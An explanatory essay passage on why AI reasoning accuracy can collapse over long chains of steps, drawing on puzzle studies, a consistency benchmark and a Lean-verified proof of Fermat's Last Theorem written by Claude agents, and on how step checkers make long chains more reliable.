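In some experiments, accuracy collapses suddenly instead of declining steadily. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing complexity. Accuracy fell gradually at first, then dropped to almost zero beyond a threshold that differed between models. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* also describes sudden drops on branching proofs beyond a certain complexity.

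Accuracy can drop suddenly even when per-step reliability stays the same, because the number of steps may grow much faster than the measure of complexity. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, *N* disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the three puzzles 77%, 36% and 2% of the time, which would look like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks.

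The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's drop in accuracy on ProLong beyond a proof depth of 16, because the number of inferences there probably grows much faster than the depth.

A constant error rate can't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most were well below their output limits. The researchers interpret this as a basic limit on how reasoning models use extra computation.

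Sinha and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that the models couldn't reason. They argue that the models followed the right plan for many steps before failing, so the models must have known the plan and failed in carrying it out. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model could know the procedure, make occasional errors while following it, and also stop early when the remaining work is very long.

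### What Humanity's First Exam measures

How long a chain the best current models can manage depends on how reliable they are at each step, and one recent benchmark seems to give a figure for that reliability. In the Google DeepMind paper *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

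The questions come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a question. The headline score is the share of families that a model answers correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and versions. The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the highest scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

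The 92.4% score counts a whole family as failed if one answer is wrong, so it is not a per-step reliability. Using it in the half-success formula would give the best model a half-success length of only about nine steps. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, which would give a half-success length of between 17 and 34 steps.

Even the single-attempt figures are a poor measure of reliability on a typical step. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, which excluded the steps that models almost never get wrong. Some questions also require several steps, such as listing the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. And 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, an error that doesn't arise in checking claims about text. A model's per-step reliability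 also depends on the kind of step. GPT-5, an older model, was about 99.99% reliable per step when adding numbers from a list.

The exam is more useful as evidence about consistency. The top five models all scored 100% when a family counted as solved after at least one success in repeated attempts. They could answer these questions but didn't do so every time. This inconsistency matters little for a single question, but a long chain without checks needs every step to succeed on the first attempt.

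### A proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems

Long chains of inference can stay reliable if something checks each step. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

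Andrew Wiles had published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and Claude's task was to put the mathematics into a form a computer could check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was working on his own computer-checked version, explains in Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026) that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument rather than the modern proof Buzzard was using.

Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents running an internal model wrote the September proof. A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

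Without checks, a project of this length would almost certainly fail. If all 29,500 theorems had to be right and the agents got each one right 99.99% of the time, the whole proof would be correct only about 5% of the time. An even chance of success would require no more than one error in about 42,500 theorems. This calculation is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because the real proof isn't a single chain and some of its theorems may not be needed.

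The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean verifies every step of a proof down to the basic axioms (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and the agent has to try again, so a failed attempt takes time but never becomes a premise for later steps.

As a result, a longer chain takes proportionally more work, but its finished steps are no less reliable. Suppose an agent proves a theorem correctly in half of its attempts, and its attempts are independent. It will fail 20 times in a row with a probability of about one in a million. If it can make up to 20 attempts at each theorem, it will complete all 29,500 about 97% of the time, averaging about two attempts per theorem.

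Retrying helps only if the step is possible. If an agent's plan relies on a false theorem, Lean will reject every attempt to prove it, and the agent has to change the plan. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to confirm that the final line expresses Fermat's theorem. That is far easier than checking the whole proof. Wiles's original proof took months to verify, and an earlier version from 1993 contained an error that he later repaired with Richard Taylor.

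### Why everyday claims are harder to check

A tool like Lean can't verify most everyday claims, because they don't follow from axioms. Logic alone can't establish where Christopher Nolan was born, for example. A checker has to find a source, decide whether to trust it, and work out what its sentences mean.

Ordinary language also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as support. In HoVer's labels, "appeared in" counts as support for "starred in" for one claim about Roger Yuan but not for another. Lean needs exact definitions, so someone would have to define "starred in" before a program could apply it. HoVer's annotators disagreed on about one claim in ten, even when they had the right articles and only two labels to choose from.

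Programs can still check some of the steps. In ProgramFC, ordinary code combines the results with "and", "or" and "not", so that step is always carried out correctly. But the inputs come from a language model that reads the evidence, and the code can't check whether the model identified the right director. Programs can also verify arithmetic, compare dates and confirm that a quotation appears in a document, but these checks don't show that the quotation supports the claim.

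Even an imperfect checker could make much longer chains possible. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right, and a second model checks them, accepting every correct step and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempted steps, the checker would accept the 90 correct ones and one wrong one, so 98.9% of accepted steps would be correct. If the first model retries each rejected step until one is accepted, the chain length at which half of attempts succeed rises from about 7 steps to 63.

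The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both misread the same ambiguous sentence, the checker will accept the error, and retrying won't help. A search that finds a separate source, or a person who reads the original document, is more likely to catch it.
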